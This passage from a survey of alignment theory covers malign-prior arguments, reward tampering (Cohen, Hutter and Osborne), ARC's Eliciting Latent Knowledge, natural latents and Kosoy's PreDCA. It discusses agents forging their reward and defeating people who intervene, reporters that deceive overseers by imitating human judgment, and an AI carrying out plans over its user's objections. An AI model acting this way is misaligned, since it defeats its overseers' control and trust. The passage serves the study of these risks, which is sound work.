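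Capture does no harm as long as the simulators reproduce people in full and don't interfere. Dai's reconstructions contain a copy of Ana with the same brain, and a pointer to the copy would return the same judgments as a pointer to the original until someone interfered. A simulation built only to deceive the AI can require much less computation. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, an essay from 2024, describes simulations that contain nothing but an AI and its observations. Such a world would contain the file but not Ana herself, so an extraction rule that looked for the brain behind the words would find either nothing or the brain of whoever composed them.

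### Whether the simulators could find the channel

Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at Oxford, objected in 2021 that the simulators couldn't know where to put their message. Cohen pictures the program as a Turing machine that computes a universe on its work tapes and writes its output on a separate tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants never see what it contains. They can't work it out from their physics either, because the instructions for output are independent of the instructions that run the universe. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine writes a 0.

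In Cohen's example, the machine has ten internal states and reads three tapes with two symbols each. That makes 10 × 2³ = 80 situations, in each of which it may write 0, write 1 or write nothing. There are 3^80 possible rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which perfect knowledge of physics doesn't reduce. Cohen argued that however clever the simulators are, their guesses can't be better than the prior's own distribution over rules. They might have to reshape large and valuable parts of their society without knowing how this affected the output. If they believed that someone would stop computing their world as soon as its output went wrong, most of them would probably oppose the attempt.

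Christiano replied that the simulators don't have to know the rule, because they only have to do better than Ana's disk, which very few rules would print. Most rules print rubbish, and the simulators can ignore those. Among the rest, he expected rules that pick up a conspicuous signal to be far more common than rules that find one particular disk on Earth. The simulators can also send many kinds of signal at once. The disk exists early in history, when there is less to confuse it with, but Christiano thought this was a small advantage.

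The symmetry between 0 and 1 matters little on this view. The simulators would send Ana's whole file so far, followed by their own continuation. A rule that swapped the two digits would get the file wrong from the start, so the data would rule it out long before the continuation. Ruling out swapped rules halves the simulators' weight, but it halves the weight of the intended hypothesis too.

Cohen then introduced a competing program that involves no simulators. It searches possible universes for data that important decisions depend on, and prints those data without altering them. Cohen guessed the length of each part and gave a range for where each guess might end up after another hour of thought.

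| Part of the description | Guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Life with purposes arises | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| The simulators guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to depart from the data at a crucial moment | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the simulators | 96 | |
| Direct search for important data | 30 | 18–100 |

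Cohen later reduced the 40 to 25, which leaves the direct search 51 bits ahead. Christiano thought the comparison was still unfair to the simulators. The 20 bits for their two decisions imply that only about one civilisation in a million makes the attempt, which Christiano found surprisingly low. A program could also search for anything that looks like a deliberate message, which would replace the 61 bits for life, timing and a correct guess. Christiano expected this to be simpler than searching for important decisions.

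Suppose a search for messages takes 15 bits. If one civilisation in a million tries, the simulators' total is 35 bits, five more than the direct search. If one in a thousand tries, the total is 25 bits, five fewer than the direct search, so the simulators outweigh it by 32 to 1. Cohen and Christiano relied on intuition alone for such numbers and ended the exchange without agreeing on them.

### Whether the simulators could understand the prior

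In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection. The simulators live in a computable universe, where nothing can evaluate the universal prior, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. At most they can simulate people who use a computable approximation.

Even that could be too slow. To be useful to the simulators, the approximation would have to run their own universe as one of its programs. Their simulation would then contain a slower copy of itself, which would contain an even slower one. By the time the simulation reached the moment when someone reads their message, that moment would be far in their own past.

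Simulated people would also have practical reasons to favour fast programs, since no one can wait for a program to compute an entire universe. The simulators' universe is a very slow program, so it would have little weight in these people's predictions. The simulators could therefore understand the users of practical priors but not affect them. They could affect the ideal prior, but without understanding who uses it.

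Defenders of Christiano's argument reply that people often influence processes they can't simulate. Suppose a government consults ten experts. One of them can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and exploit the weaknesses of the other nine, without simulating the government. Chess programs also use crude models of distant moves, and some play quite well by treating those moves as random.

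Nostalgebraist answered that a small error can sometimes completely change the result. When air flows around a wing, a very thin layer next to the surface behaves differently from the rest of the air, and a calculation that omits this layer gets the forces on the wing wrong. A model in which the simulators know the prior perfectly might omit something just as important. Each approximation the simulators consider contains a coarser one, and nobody has worked out what the series leads to.

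Reflective oracles allow programs to reason about a prior that includes them, but the oracles' answers may be uninformative. If the simulators always did the opposite of what the oracle predicted, the oracle could avoid a contradiction only by answering at random. One defender replied that the answers need not be completely random. If there were 2^100 possible actions and only two were consistent with the oracle's answers, the oracle would still convey 99 bits. Both sides agreed that a formal model would help, but one side doubted that anyone could build a realistic model.

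These difficulties seem less serious for a pointer than for a prediction. Christiano was thinking of systems that reason about the universal prior as a mathematical object, without running its programs. Suppose the designers define Ana as the shortest program that matches her file. The simulators then need to find only two events, Ana typing her answers and the designers writing the definition, and a computable universe can contain both.

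These civilisations would still need a reason to act. Nobody has to run their universe, so they can influence the definition only through other people's reasoning about what they would do. Christiano acknowledged that the argument fails if no civilisation in this position acts on such reasoning.

Civilisations might also reach a truce. Xu suggests that if everyone distrusts the universal prior, nobody will use it or spend resources on manipulating it. Nostalgebraist instead imagines everyone using the prior safely, because each civilisation expects others to reason as it does and so refrains from manipulation. Both arrangements depend on civilisations reasoning alike. Xu's could break down in a universe with so much computing power that people start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as they discover it.

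### Whether believing in the simulators is a mistake

Some critics accept that simulators may have most of the weight but deny that this is a problem. They argue that if the prior is a sound guide and favours a simulation, we probably are in one, and the AI is right to take that into account. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes this as its author's former view.

*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* explains why the AI's odds may differ from ours. In its example, an AI must predict, during a dispute with aliens, whether the president of humanity will later approve of going to war or of giving in. War would turn out better by any ordinary calculation. But simulating an AI in this situation takes few resources, so there could be millions of simulations for every real case, and the AI concludes that it is probably in one.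 It also reasons that most simulators would have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and would show it an approving president if humanity gave in. It therefore recommends giving in.

A farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens asks why anyone would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail just to influence an AI. The AI agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. Simulators have good reason to fake the AI's observations but little reason to fake the farmer's, so the two can reach different conclusions from the same world.

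Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, attributes this difference to the AI's Cartesian design. A Cartesian agent's hypotheses have to explain its own data, including why it is this AI rather than another person or object. The intended hypothesis needs a long bridge to do this, whereas simulators can put a copy of the data where a short bridge can locate it. Kosoy therefore thinks that any Cartesian AI is at risk if it prefers simple explanations and can work out what simulators would do, even if it doesn't use Solomonoff's prior.

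A related point changed the mind of the 2025 essay's author, after conversations with Sam Eisenstat and other researchers. We know that whatever makes predictions about our universe is a part of it. The universal prior doesn't include this assumption, so under it the data might come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The intended hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to something that makes decisions. Simulators care only about decision makers, so their hypothesis includes most of that information without extra bits. The author couldn't tell whether this saves more bits than it takes to specify the simulators' physics, but no longer considered the argument obviously flawed.

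The author still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, the simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and provide a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants would have to care a lot about other universes, and they might have to coordinate with rival simulators whose own prior-based plans they can't compute. Our universe would have to be computable, and the AI would somehow have to work out what such distant beings want.

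The 2024 essay identifies another mistake in what people ask of the AI. The AI should weigh each possibility by what is at stake, because a decision usually matters far more in the real world than in a small simulation. Suppose it is 99% sure that it is in a simulation containing one person, and 1% sure that it is in the real world with eight billion. In expectation, its decision affects about one simulated person and 80 million real ones, so it should act almost entirely as if the world were real. But to count what is at stake, the AI has to recognise people inside a world program, which the pointer was supposed to let it do.

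### Changing the prior

Several proposals would reduce the simulators' weight by changing the prior. The usual penalty on running time, one bit for each doubling, may be too weak. A universe that runs 10^30 times as long as ours is penalized an extra 100 bits, so in the invented table the simulators would still lead by 390 bits. A much harsher penalty would also remove the universe program that the designers want to keep.

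One participant in the discussion of the 2025 essay preferred strict limits on both program length and running time. A predictor built this way is computable, and its errors, measured in bits, exceed those of any program within the limits by at most about that program's length. Another participant objected that the limits would usually exclude our universe, so the remaining hypotheses would no longer describe the world. They might include efficient predictors with goals of their own, which could save their few deliberate errors for the moments that mattered most.

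In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) penalise memory instead of time. Their AI runs in a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about the reward it receives before the operator leaves. It can't affect the outside world until then, so it has no reason to seek power there. But it has to learn this from data that may also fit hypotheses in which its reward depends on outside events. Those hypotheses require storing more information about the world, so the memory penalty gives them less weight. Cohen and colleagues prove, under an assumption they also test empirically, that the AI eventually adopts a model in which nothing it does to the outside world affects its reward.

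While it learns, the AI sometimes hands control to a human mentor for a whole episode. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more from it. Since it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, there is only a finite amount to learn, and the hand-overs become rare. The AI ends up earning at least as much reward as the mentor would.

A memory penalty should also count against simulators, whose universe needs far more storage than a room. But the guarantee only holds eventually. In the episodes it controls, the AI plans with the single most probable model, so a malign model would have complete control while it remained the most probable. The penalty also discourages the AI from modelling most of Ana's life. The AI might model her accurately at the keyboard but make no prediction about what she would conclude after a month at home with her family.

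Xu discusses a way to make the simulators' task harder without penalising slow or large programs. The designers could choose the reference machine according to very precise historical data. Simulators would then have to reproduce that history exactly to learn which version of the prior to target, and many might not try. This assumes that simulating an exact history takes a lot of computation, and that simulators in different universes can't share the work by targeting different versions.

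Choosing the machine at random has a serious disadvantage for a pointer, because the choice might determine who counts as Ana. Even for ordinary predictions, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) identifies a tension between two common defences of the method. One is that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate, and the other is that computable approximations exist. A designer who relies on an approximation can't assume that the convergence result applies to it.

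The designers could also write the simulators' main advantage into the prior by giving weight only to data that reach someone who uses the prior for important decisions. The intended hypothesis would then need no extra bits to specify this information. Cohen's direct search does something similar within the ordinary prior. Christiano doubted that this search would have a short description, because describing a prior in its own language usually takes far more bits than describing a simple universe with life in it. If the designers wrote the condition in by hand, its length wouldn't matter, but they would need a definition of "someone who uses the prior for important decisions" that works in an arbitrary world program.

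Kosoy thinks a reliable defence probably has to abandon the Cartesian design, so that no hypothesis is favoured for giving the AI a shorter bridge to its data. Later schemes that try to locate a user or a file also include more specific safeguards. One discards hypotheses in which a hostile agent came before the AI, and another counts only the file's earliest occurrence in a world's history.

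## Pointing at a judgment or at the channel that reports it (since 2020)

Even if no simulators interfere and the AI has found the right universe with Ana in it, her recorded answers fit several pointers. One returns her considered judgment, another the motion of her fingers, and a third the contents of the memory cell where the computer stores her answer. Since 2020, researchers have studied what an AI would do with this ambiguity and whether its designers could remove it.

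### From Ana's brain to the memory cell

When Ana decides to reject a plan, she presses two keys, and the computer stores the result as charges in a memory chip, which the AI reads. Normally, her decision, the key presses and the stored charges all agree.

The memory cell probably has the shortest extraction rule, because the AI already needs a bridge from the chip to its own data and a pointer to Ana's answer can reuse that bridge. In the earlier example, a rule that reads Ana's fingers took 200 bits and one that reads her cortex took 230. If the instruction to reuse the bridge takes 10 bits, the memory-cell rule has 2^190 times the weight of the finger rule and 2^220 times the weight of the cortex rule.

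The rules disagree only when something goes wrong:

| What happens | Judgment | Fingers | Memory cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | no | no | no |
| Ana presses the wrong keys | no | yes | yes |
| Ana types what her employer wants to see | no | yes | yes |
| A fault or an intruder changes the memory cell | no | no | yes |

These cases don't help the judgment rule, because the AI's data come from the memory cell and always agree with it. Suppose Ana mistypes 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no answers. To reproduce the data, the judgment rule must also specify which 10 she mistyped, which takes about 78 bits. The memory-cell rule needs no corrections. The designers could ask Ana to check the record and fix her mistakes, which would remove the 78-bit penalty, but the judgment rule would still be 220 bits longer.

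### Near and distant readings of a reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would notice and exploit this kind of ambiguity. They consider an agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. Suppose Ana sends it a large reward whenever she is satisfied with the state of the world. The agent could take its goal to be whatever satisfied her (a distant reading) or the arrival of the reward itself (a near reading). No observation can refute the near reading, because everything the agent learns about Ana's satisfaction comes with a reward signal.

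However, an experiment could refute the distant reading. The agent could write a high reward into its own memory while Ana was dissatisfied. If its program adds up the numbers stored there, the forged reward will count, as the near reading predicts. Cohen and colleagues had made a similar point about AIXI in their paper on the AI in a sealed room. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Since this is true, AIXI will probably come to believe it, and will take control of the key if it can.

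The 2022 argument assumes that

1. the agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does;
2. it understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them;
3. it has no strong initial bias against the near reading;
4. an experiment to separate the readings would cost little, whichever one is true;
5. an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out;
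6. an advanced agent can usually beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

If all six hold, the agent will probably run the experiment, seize control of its reward, and defeat anyone who tries to stop it. The experiment can be worthwhile even for an agent that considers the near reading unlikely. Suppose honest work earns one point 90% of the time, and the agent gives the near reading a probability of 1%. If the distant reading is right, the agent loses at most one point by forging one reward. If the near reading is right, it gains 100,000 points by forging the next million rewards, so the expected gain is about 1,000 points.

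The main dispute is whether such an agent would pursue reward at all. The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argue that reward shapes an agent's goals during training but doesn't necessarily become one of them. Similarly, a monk may correctly predict that a drug would feel wonderful but refuse it because it would change what he cares about. Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to work out where reward comes from. For example, an agent that gets 50 tries at each of many unfamiliar video games has to discover what counts as success in each one. Even Pope expects that an agent might take over its reward button, if only to stop people from changing its goals.

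Whether Assumption 3 holds depends on what the agent has to model. Cohen accepts that it would probably fail for an agent that had only ever seen chess boards, because "the world is a chess board, and winning earns reward" is much shorter than a theory of the Earth that includes a computer running chess games. But Ana's AI has to model the physical world anyway, including its own memory, so the near reading adds few bits.

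Designers can try to make some of the other assumptions false. An agent that cares only about the next few minutes has little to gain from experiments, and one that closely imitates people may never run any. These designs could make the AI safer, but they don't make its goal refer to Ana's judgment.

### A reporter that translates and one that imitates

Designers might instead train a separate program to tell them what the AI knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), analyses this idea. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. A program called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the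 predictor must represent the trick somewhere in its calculations.

A second program, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters could pass this training:

- A *direct translator* finds the facts in the predictor's model and puts them in human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator checks which points contain the diamond.
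- A *human simulator* takes only the plan and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

The human simulator, or imitator, would report that the diamond was safe whenever the video was convincing enough to fool people. If Ana's AI used an imitator's answers to choose plans, a plan that deceived her would score as well as one that worked. If people made mistakes in the training answers, the imitator would fit those answers better than the translator, because it would reproduce the mistakes. ARC suggested penalising an answer only when a person was confident that another answer was clearly better.

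If the answers are perfect, the choice between the translator and the imitator depends on which kind of program the training method favors. The imitator's length depends only on the person being imitated, while the translator gets longer as the predictor's concepts become more remote from human ones, for example if the predictor describes a room full of people in terms of fields. The translator can therefore be the longer program, even though it needs only definitions of human concepts and the imitator needs a whole model of human reasoning.

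ARC made this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor simulates every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block, and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, whereas the imitator needs only the rules for how objects behave. A patternless object in a square of 100 by 100 cells takes about 10,000 bits to store, but the rule "it moves diagonally, one step at a time" is equally short whatever the object's size.

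The imitator might be even shorter, because a predictor that models people well already contains most of what it needs. If the world program includes Ana, the imitator could show her the video and read her answer from the file.

ARC then looked for ways to favour the translator, and tried to construct a case in which each would fail.

| Remedy | Why it might favour the translator | How an imitator could still win |
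|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to fool the observers, then labels the video | The operator knows about tricks that observers miss | It checks for every trick a person could think of |
| AI assistants help people do science | People can label cases that once baffled them | The predictor may learn things more cheaply than assisted science can |
| People adopt whatever model predicts best | They now know what the predictor knows | The best model may have no part that means "diamond" |
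| Penalise length | Definitions are shorter than a model of a person | In a large predictor, the definitions become long |
| Penalise running time | The translator looks up answers that the imitator must work out | Lookup may be slow in a huge predictor, and human reasoning easy to simulate |
| Penalise reliance on things the predictor computes late | A theft happens before any clue to it appears on video | It can answer as soon as it knows what people will believe |
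| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | The translator relies on details of one predictor | It can memorise a simple predictor and give nonsense with any other |
| Penalise inconsistent answers across cases | Honest answers should agree without extra effort | It can choose answers that look consistent |

ARC's counterexample to the penalty on late computation is a robber who rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond and will steal it only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, the imitator can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, so it can answer "yes" before the predictor has computed whether the theft takes place.

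With unlimited computing power, assisted science could continue until people knew everything the predictor knew. They would still have to find the diamond in a model with no part that means "diamond". ARC compares this to receiving the code that runs our universe, along with a program that turns it into a video of us walking around. People might quickly recognise how the code corresponds to ordinary things, but ARC could not specify a way of knowing they were right that would work for any model. Penalising reporters that work with many predictors is also a weak remedy for a world program, since a short one is easy to memorise.

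Some of these counterexamples are stronger than others. ARC thought it quite possible that some consistency check would make honesty much easier to compute than deception. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that the problem could be solved even in the worst case. In practice, ARC would train many different reporters and distrust any plan if even one reported tampering.

ARC also proposed a way to get from honest facts to a considered judgment. Ana would compare possible versions of herself a day from now, using simple questions such as whether each had eaten or been hurt, and choose the one she trusted most. That version would choose a successor in the same way, and after many steps the last one would judge the AI's plan. This judge would not live in the world the plan produced, so the AI couldn't improve the verdict by making people in that world easier to please.

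Subtle manipulation could still corrupt the chain. Suppose a ten-second advertisement leads Ana, five years later, to devote her life to making paperclips. Nothing in those years looks wrong to her. ARC suggested comparing her with versions of herself who saw other advertisements and didn't become obsessed with paperclips. That requires the AI to work out what would have happened if she had seen those advertisements instead, which ARC thought might be a separate problem.

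### What feedback alone cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned part of ARC's argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have the same reports, so they can check its answers about those measurements. Nobody measures sunshine, so the reward can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

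An honest agent gives its best estimate of the sunshine. Another agent simulates the developers' evaluation and gives whatever answer they would accept. Both can earn full reward, even if the developers make no mistakes during training. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest agent.

More capable agents don't avoid the problem, because the proof concerns agents that choose the best policy after any change in their environment. If such an agent's reward depends on the actual wind and the wind gauge jams at "no wind", the agent estimates the wind from the other measurements.

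The theorem rules out only certainty, so training might still produce an honest agent. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine how the agent works internally. A preference for short programs is one such method, since two programs of different lengths can behave identically in training. But the Game of Life example suggests that this preference could select the imitator.

### Things that exist in Ana's model

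An honest translator also needs something in the AI's model that corresponds to each of Ana's concepts. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the model may contain nothing that does. People mostly care about latent variables, which they infer rather than observe. Ana sees patterns of light, but she cares about trees and people. She wants her brother to be happy, not just look happy to her.

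Wentworth's extreme example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, an AI can't make them happy, and persuading the person that the ghosts are happy doesn't give that person what they wanted. More generally, an AI that uses Ana's model of the world may predict badly, but the things she values may not be defined in the AI's own model.

Asking Ana for verdicts doesn't avoid this difficulty. Suppose the AI shows her pictures from two possible worlds, one of which contains a genocide that the news doesn't report. She may rank them equally because she sees no sign of it. If she ranks worlds low when the news shows mass graves, the AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to go unreported. It has then learned how her rankings respond to pictures, although she cares about what happens to the victims.

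Her choices are no better as evidence, because they depend only on her estimates and on what she can affect. We can't infer from them how much she values the happiness of strangers whose lives she will never influence. This limit applies even to a perfectly rational person, whereas the planner and reward theorems concern irrational people.

A later review of *The Pointers Problem* objects that it treats a person's model as fixed, although people learn. The review proposes a permanent but very loose model, with a set of states S₀ and a reward function r. Every more detailed hypothesis, with states S, must include a map ι from S to S₀, so the value of a detailed state s is

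r(ι(s))

Ana's loose model might distinguish only "my brother is well" from "my brother is ill". A hypothesis about quantum fields would have to specify which arrangements of fields count as each, and those arrangements would have to change in ways the loose model allows. Ana could then learn new physics without losing track of what she cares about. But hypotheses that match fields to her brother's health differently may predict exactly the same observations, and the review leaves open what an agent could be expected to learn in that case.

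### When two models must share a concept

In practice, people learn one another's concepts quite easily. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down the possible meanings. Different neural networks also seem to arrive at similar internal concepts. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, two models must share a concept.

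Suppose Ana and the AI make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each variable must account for everything the observations have in common, so that once its value is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. This condition is called mediation. Ana's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the AI's, whatever variable the AI uses, exactly when X₁ alone determines Ana's variable and X₂ alone does too. This second condition is called redundancy, and a variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

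Temperature is an example. Two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium each reveal its temperature, and once that is known, the details of one part reveal nothing more about the other.

If each observation determines Ana's variable, the variable is information that the observations share, so the AI's variable must contain it too. Conversely, the AI could use either X₁ or X₂ as its variable. Ana's variable is certain to be a function of the AI's in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it.

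This theorem can apply to the report and not to the judgment. Suppose X₁ is the signal from Ana's keyboard and X₂ is the memory cell's content. As long as the equipment works, the typed word satisfies both conditions, but her judgment doesn't. If she makes a typing mistake, it appears in both the signal and the memory cell, and her judgment can't explain why they agree.

Observations that leave Ana's brain by separate routes would be better, such as what she types and what she tells her sister that evening. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and each observation independently misstates her judgment 1% of the time. Her judgment then satisfies the conditions with an error of about 0.08 bits, but the typed word does so with an error of only 0.14 bits. Wentworth and Lorell allow for small errors by weakening the guarantee. Both variables therefore remain approximately natural, because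 the rare mistakes that distinguish them fall within the margin of error.

A third route, such as a letter to a friend, would help. When Ana mistypes, the conversation and the letter still usually agree, and the typed word doesn't explain their agreement. The designers would have to choose these observations deliberately, because the theorem assumes that both agents already agree on how to divide the data.

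*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies shared concepts by representing an agent's experience as a string instead of using probabilities. It requires that one can recover the concepts and the experience from each other. A good set of concepts divides the experience into parts that don't repeat one another or add anything new. Two agents should also be able to align their concepts with little communication, as when one checks that the other means the same thing by "avocado". By this standard, an AI might have little reason to keep Ana's judgment and her typed answer as separate concepts, since they repeat each other almost perfectly.

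## Finding the user among the programs a universe runs (2021–2025)

Most of the pointers described so far need a rule for locating Ana or her report inside a world program, and the prior ranks those rules by length. In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which the AI needs no such rule. One fixed mathematical operation determines which computations a physical universe runs, and the AI can look for Ana among them. In 2022 Kosoy turned the theory into PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a protocol under which an AI would find its user and work out what the user wants.

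### Laws that depend on a camera

A Cartesian agent's hypotheses predict its own percepts, so a law counts as simple if it is easy to state in terms of those percepts. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, calls this Cartesian privilege and contrasts it with scientific practice. Physicists call a theory elegant because of its equations for particles or fields, even though the equations for the colour of each point on somebody's retina would be extremely complicated.

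Suppose someone throws a towel over the AI's camera and every pixel turns black. One hypothesis is that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black. A Cartesian agent's world model already describes how the world produces its camera's pixels, so adding this exception might take only 20 extra bits. The agent therefore gives the hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. It gives similar weight to many other strange things that might happen when the picture goes black, which adds up to more doubt about physics than a towel should cause.

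The camera has no special status in physics, so a law that made an exception for it would have to specify which atoms make up the camera and which voltages count as black. In the invented comparison between the intended hypothesis and the simulators' hypothesis, the address and extraction rule for Ana's file took 800 bits. If specifying the camera takes about as many, the exception takes 820 bits instead of 20.

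Cartesian agents also have trouble with theories of their own origins. People favour evolution partly because it explains why they exist, and they can then use the theory to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so there is nothing for such a theory to explain.

### Beliefs about physics and about programs

A hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's theory describes both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. The physical state belongs to a set Φ, which can differ between hypotheses, so one may describe particles and another fields. The set Γ contains every possible table that assigns an output to each program, including tables in which the program "2 + 2" returns 5. Even an AI with unlimited computing power needs these incorrect tables, because it will ask how the universe would differ if a program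 had returned something else.

The hypothesis, written Θ, is a joint belief about Γ and Φ that specifies how the physical state depends on what programs output. Θ is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. For example, an AI that knows little about a coin might hold every distribution in which the chance of heads is between 40% and 60%, and judge each plan by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to this way of handling uncertainty.

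Sets are useful here partly because they let an agent smaller than its world leave open the details it can't describe. The next step of the theory also requires them. An AI that was certain of every program's output could no longer ask what would change if an output were different, and according to Kosoy, the theory would then imply that more or less all programs are always running.

### The bridge transform

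On this theory, the universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program given a different output. For example, 2^82,589,933 − 1 is a prime number with almost 25 million digits. If a program that tests for primes had rejected it, news reports and reference books would be different, so some computer must have run such a test. Probably nobody has tested a typical number of that length, and nothing in the universe depends on the result.

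Kosoy and Appel make this precise with the bridge transform, which turns Θ into a belief about triples (y, α, x). The table of outputs is y, the physical state is x, and α is the set of tables that the physical facts can't distinguish from y. The universe runs a program if all the tables in α agree on what that program returns. To check whether a distribution over triples is allowed, one replaces each y with any other table, discards the cases where the new table isn't in α, and then ignores α. The result must be consistent with Θ for every choice of replacements.

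For example, suppose the only program returns 0 or 1, and the only physical object is a lamp. According to Θ, the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program returns 1 and with probability 0.2 if it returns 0. These distributions differ by 0.7, and the transform gives a probability of at least 0.7 that the universe runs the program. If the lamp were equally likely to be on in both cases, this lower limit would be zero.

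There is no upper limit, because a closer look at the physics might always reveal another effect of the program, perhaps on the exact temperature of the lamp. This one-sidedness later caused the theory's most serious problem.

The universe runs the program that returns Ana's decision when she reads a certain question, because if that program had returned "yes" instead of "no", her fingers would have moved differently and the file would contain a different word. The AI locates itself in the same way, by checking on which histories of actions and percepts the universe runs its own code. This defines what it means for a world to contain an algorithm, a definition Soares had found missing.

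None of this lengthens the hypothesis, since the transform is the same for every universe. In the invented comparison, removing the 800 bits for the intended bridge and the 200 for the simulators' channel leaves 1,000 bits for the intended hypothesis and 1,110 for the simulators', so the intended hypothesis is now 110 bits shorter. The simulators' hypothesis could still be the shorter one if their universe had much simpler physics, so PreDCA includes further protection against simulators.

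### Measuring agency and inferring goals

A universe runs an enormous number of programs, and most of them aren't people. PreDCA measures how well a program G pursues a utility function U by comparing it with random policies:

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G)]

Here π is a policy drawn at random from some baseline distribution. U(π) is the utility expected if that policy took the program's place in the universe, and U(G) is the utility expected from what the program actually does. If only one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the program, g is 10. The probability that G has the utility function U is then

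P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G)] = 2^(g − K(U))

The goal with the highest score g − K(U) best explains a program's behaviour, and the program counts as an agent if that score is high.

Suppose Ana takes one item from each of 20 baskets. Each basket holds eight items, one of them red, and she always takes the red one. If the baseline chooses uniformly, one random policy in 2^60 does as well, so g is 60. If "take red things" needs 15 bits, its score is 45. The rival goal "take exactly these 20 items" fits her behaviour equally well, but listing the items takes 60 bits, so its score is 0. If Ana takes a green item once by mistake, 141 of the 2^60 possible sequences contain at least as many red items as hers, so the score of "take red things" falls to about 38, still far above zero.

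The formula seems to avoid the greedy explanation, on which Ana wants whatever she does. Mindermann and Armstrong had shown that simplicity alone favours such explanations. But much depends on the baseline. One commenter pointed out that, with a uniform baseline, "do exactly what this brain would do" becomes the best explanation after enough choices. Each mistake lowers the score of a sensible goal, while the greedy goal is penalised only once, for the length of the brain's description, even if that is billions of bits.

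Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours short programs. A policy drawn at random from this baseline matches Ana's with probability at least about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the program for her brain. Her g therefore can't be much more than K, so the greedy goal scores about zero. The goal of taking red things also no longer scores well, because a very short program can achieve it. Only goals that are easy to state and hard for short programs to achieve get high scores.

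If the measure ignored how much computation a policy uses, few goals would be hard in this sense, since a short program could search for the best policy for almost any goal. The measure therefore has to penalize computation, even when the AI itself has unlimited computing power. Kosoy treats this penalty as a further parameter, but nobody has shown that any particular choice of it gives sensible goals for humans.

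### Agents that could have prevented the AI

With these tools, PreDCA applies the same procedure to every hypothesis in the AI's prior:

1. Find the AI's precursors, meaning the agents that could have prevented it from existing.
2. Discard the hypothesis if any precursor is clearly neither a human, an animal nor an earlier AI.
3. Decide which of the remaining precursors are human.
4. Infer their utility functions and pursue a combination of them.

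The AI classifies an agent H as a precursor if it finds some policy that, had H followed it, would have kept the universe from ever running the AI's code. Ana qualifies because she could have left the AI switched off. The engineer who could have refused to build its processor also qualifies, as does a cat that could have chewed through the power cable.

This definition doesn't work if a hypothesis implies with certainty that Ana switched on the AI. Assuming she didn't would then contradict the hypothesis, and the mathematics would give no useful result. Kosoy tries to fix this by using vaguer versions of the hypothesis that take few extra bits to describe, hoping that some leave Ana's choice open. Kosoy still lists possible major holes in the definition of a precursor among the protocol's main weaknesses.

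An agent whose existence depends on what the AI does can't be a precursor, so the AI can't create an easily pleased person and adopt them as its user. It also has no reason to alter Ana's wishes, because it infers them from the program she was before it began to affect her. That program specifies what she would do in any situation, including ones she never faced, so the AI isn't limited to the actions it has observed.

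The AI also has no file of verdicts to falsify, since its goal doesn't depend on what anyone types. But once it is confident that it has identified Ana and her goals, it will defer to her only as far as those goals require, so it may carry out a plan that the inferred utility function favours even if she objects. Kosoy acknowledges this and suggests that tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning might reduce the danger.

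### Which precursor is the user

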